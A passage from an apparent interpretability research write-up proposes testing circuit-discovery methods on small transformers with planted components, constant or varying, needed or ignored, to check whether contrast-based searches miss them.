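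The gates cover only attention heads. Most of the components that Li and Subramani found in every Llama-3.2-3B task circuit were MLP blocks, so a search for infrastructure would also need gates on those blocks or their neurons.

### A test with a planted component

This procedure should be tested on a model whose missed share is already known before anyone relies on its results. Miller and colleagues' compiled network, in which resampling overlooked a connection that the program needs, is a useful precedent. Chen and colleagues built AND, OR and ADDER gates into a one-layer transformer to check what different search methods find. A model that learns its task from data would be a more realistic test.

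A researcher could give a small transformer a component that writes the same vector on every prompt. During training, the researcher would switch the component off for half the examples and train the model to answer "unknown" on those and normally on the rest. After training, the component stays on, so contrasting two prompts would not reveal it, but setting it to zero should turn every answer into "unknown". If only 30% of the question types follow this rule, the component's true importance is 30% of the model's accuracy, and the researcher can check whether the procedure returns that figure.

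Other planted components would test for false alarms and for backups.

| Planted component | Contrast score | Damage when zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Varies, and the model needs it | High | High |
| Constant, and the model needs it | Zero | High |
| Constant, and the model ignores it | Zero | None |
| Two constant copies, either of which is enough | Zero | None singly, high together |

Training doesn't always produce the intended mechanism. Quirke trained a small transformer on addition and subtraction from three random starting points, and only one run developed the compact internal state that the experiment required. The researcher would therefore have to confirm by ablation that each model depends on its planted component before using it as a test.

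A planted component is also in one known place, whereas a natural constant signal may be spread over thousands of neurons, each contributing too little to be noticed when neurons are searched one at a time. Dividing the planted vector among more and more neurons would show how thinly a signal can be spread before the procedure misses it.
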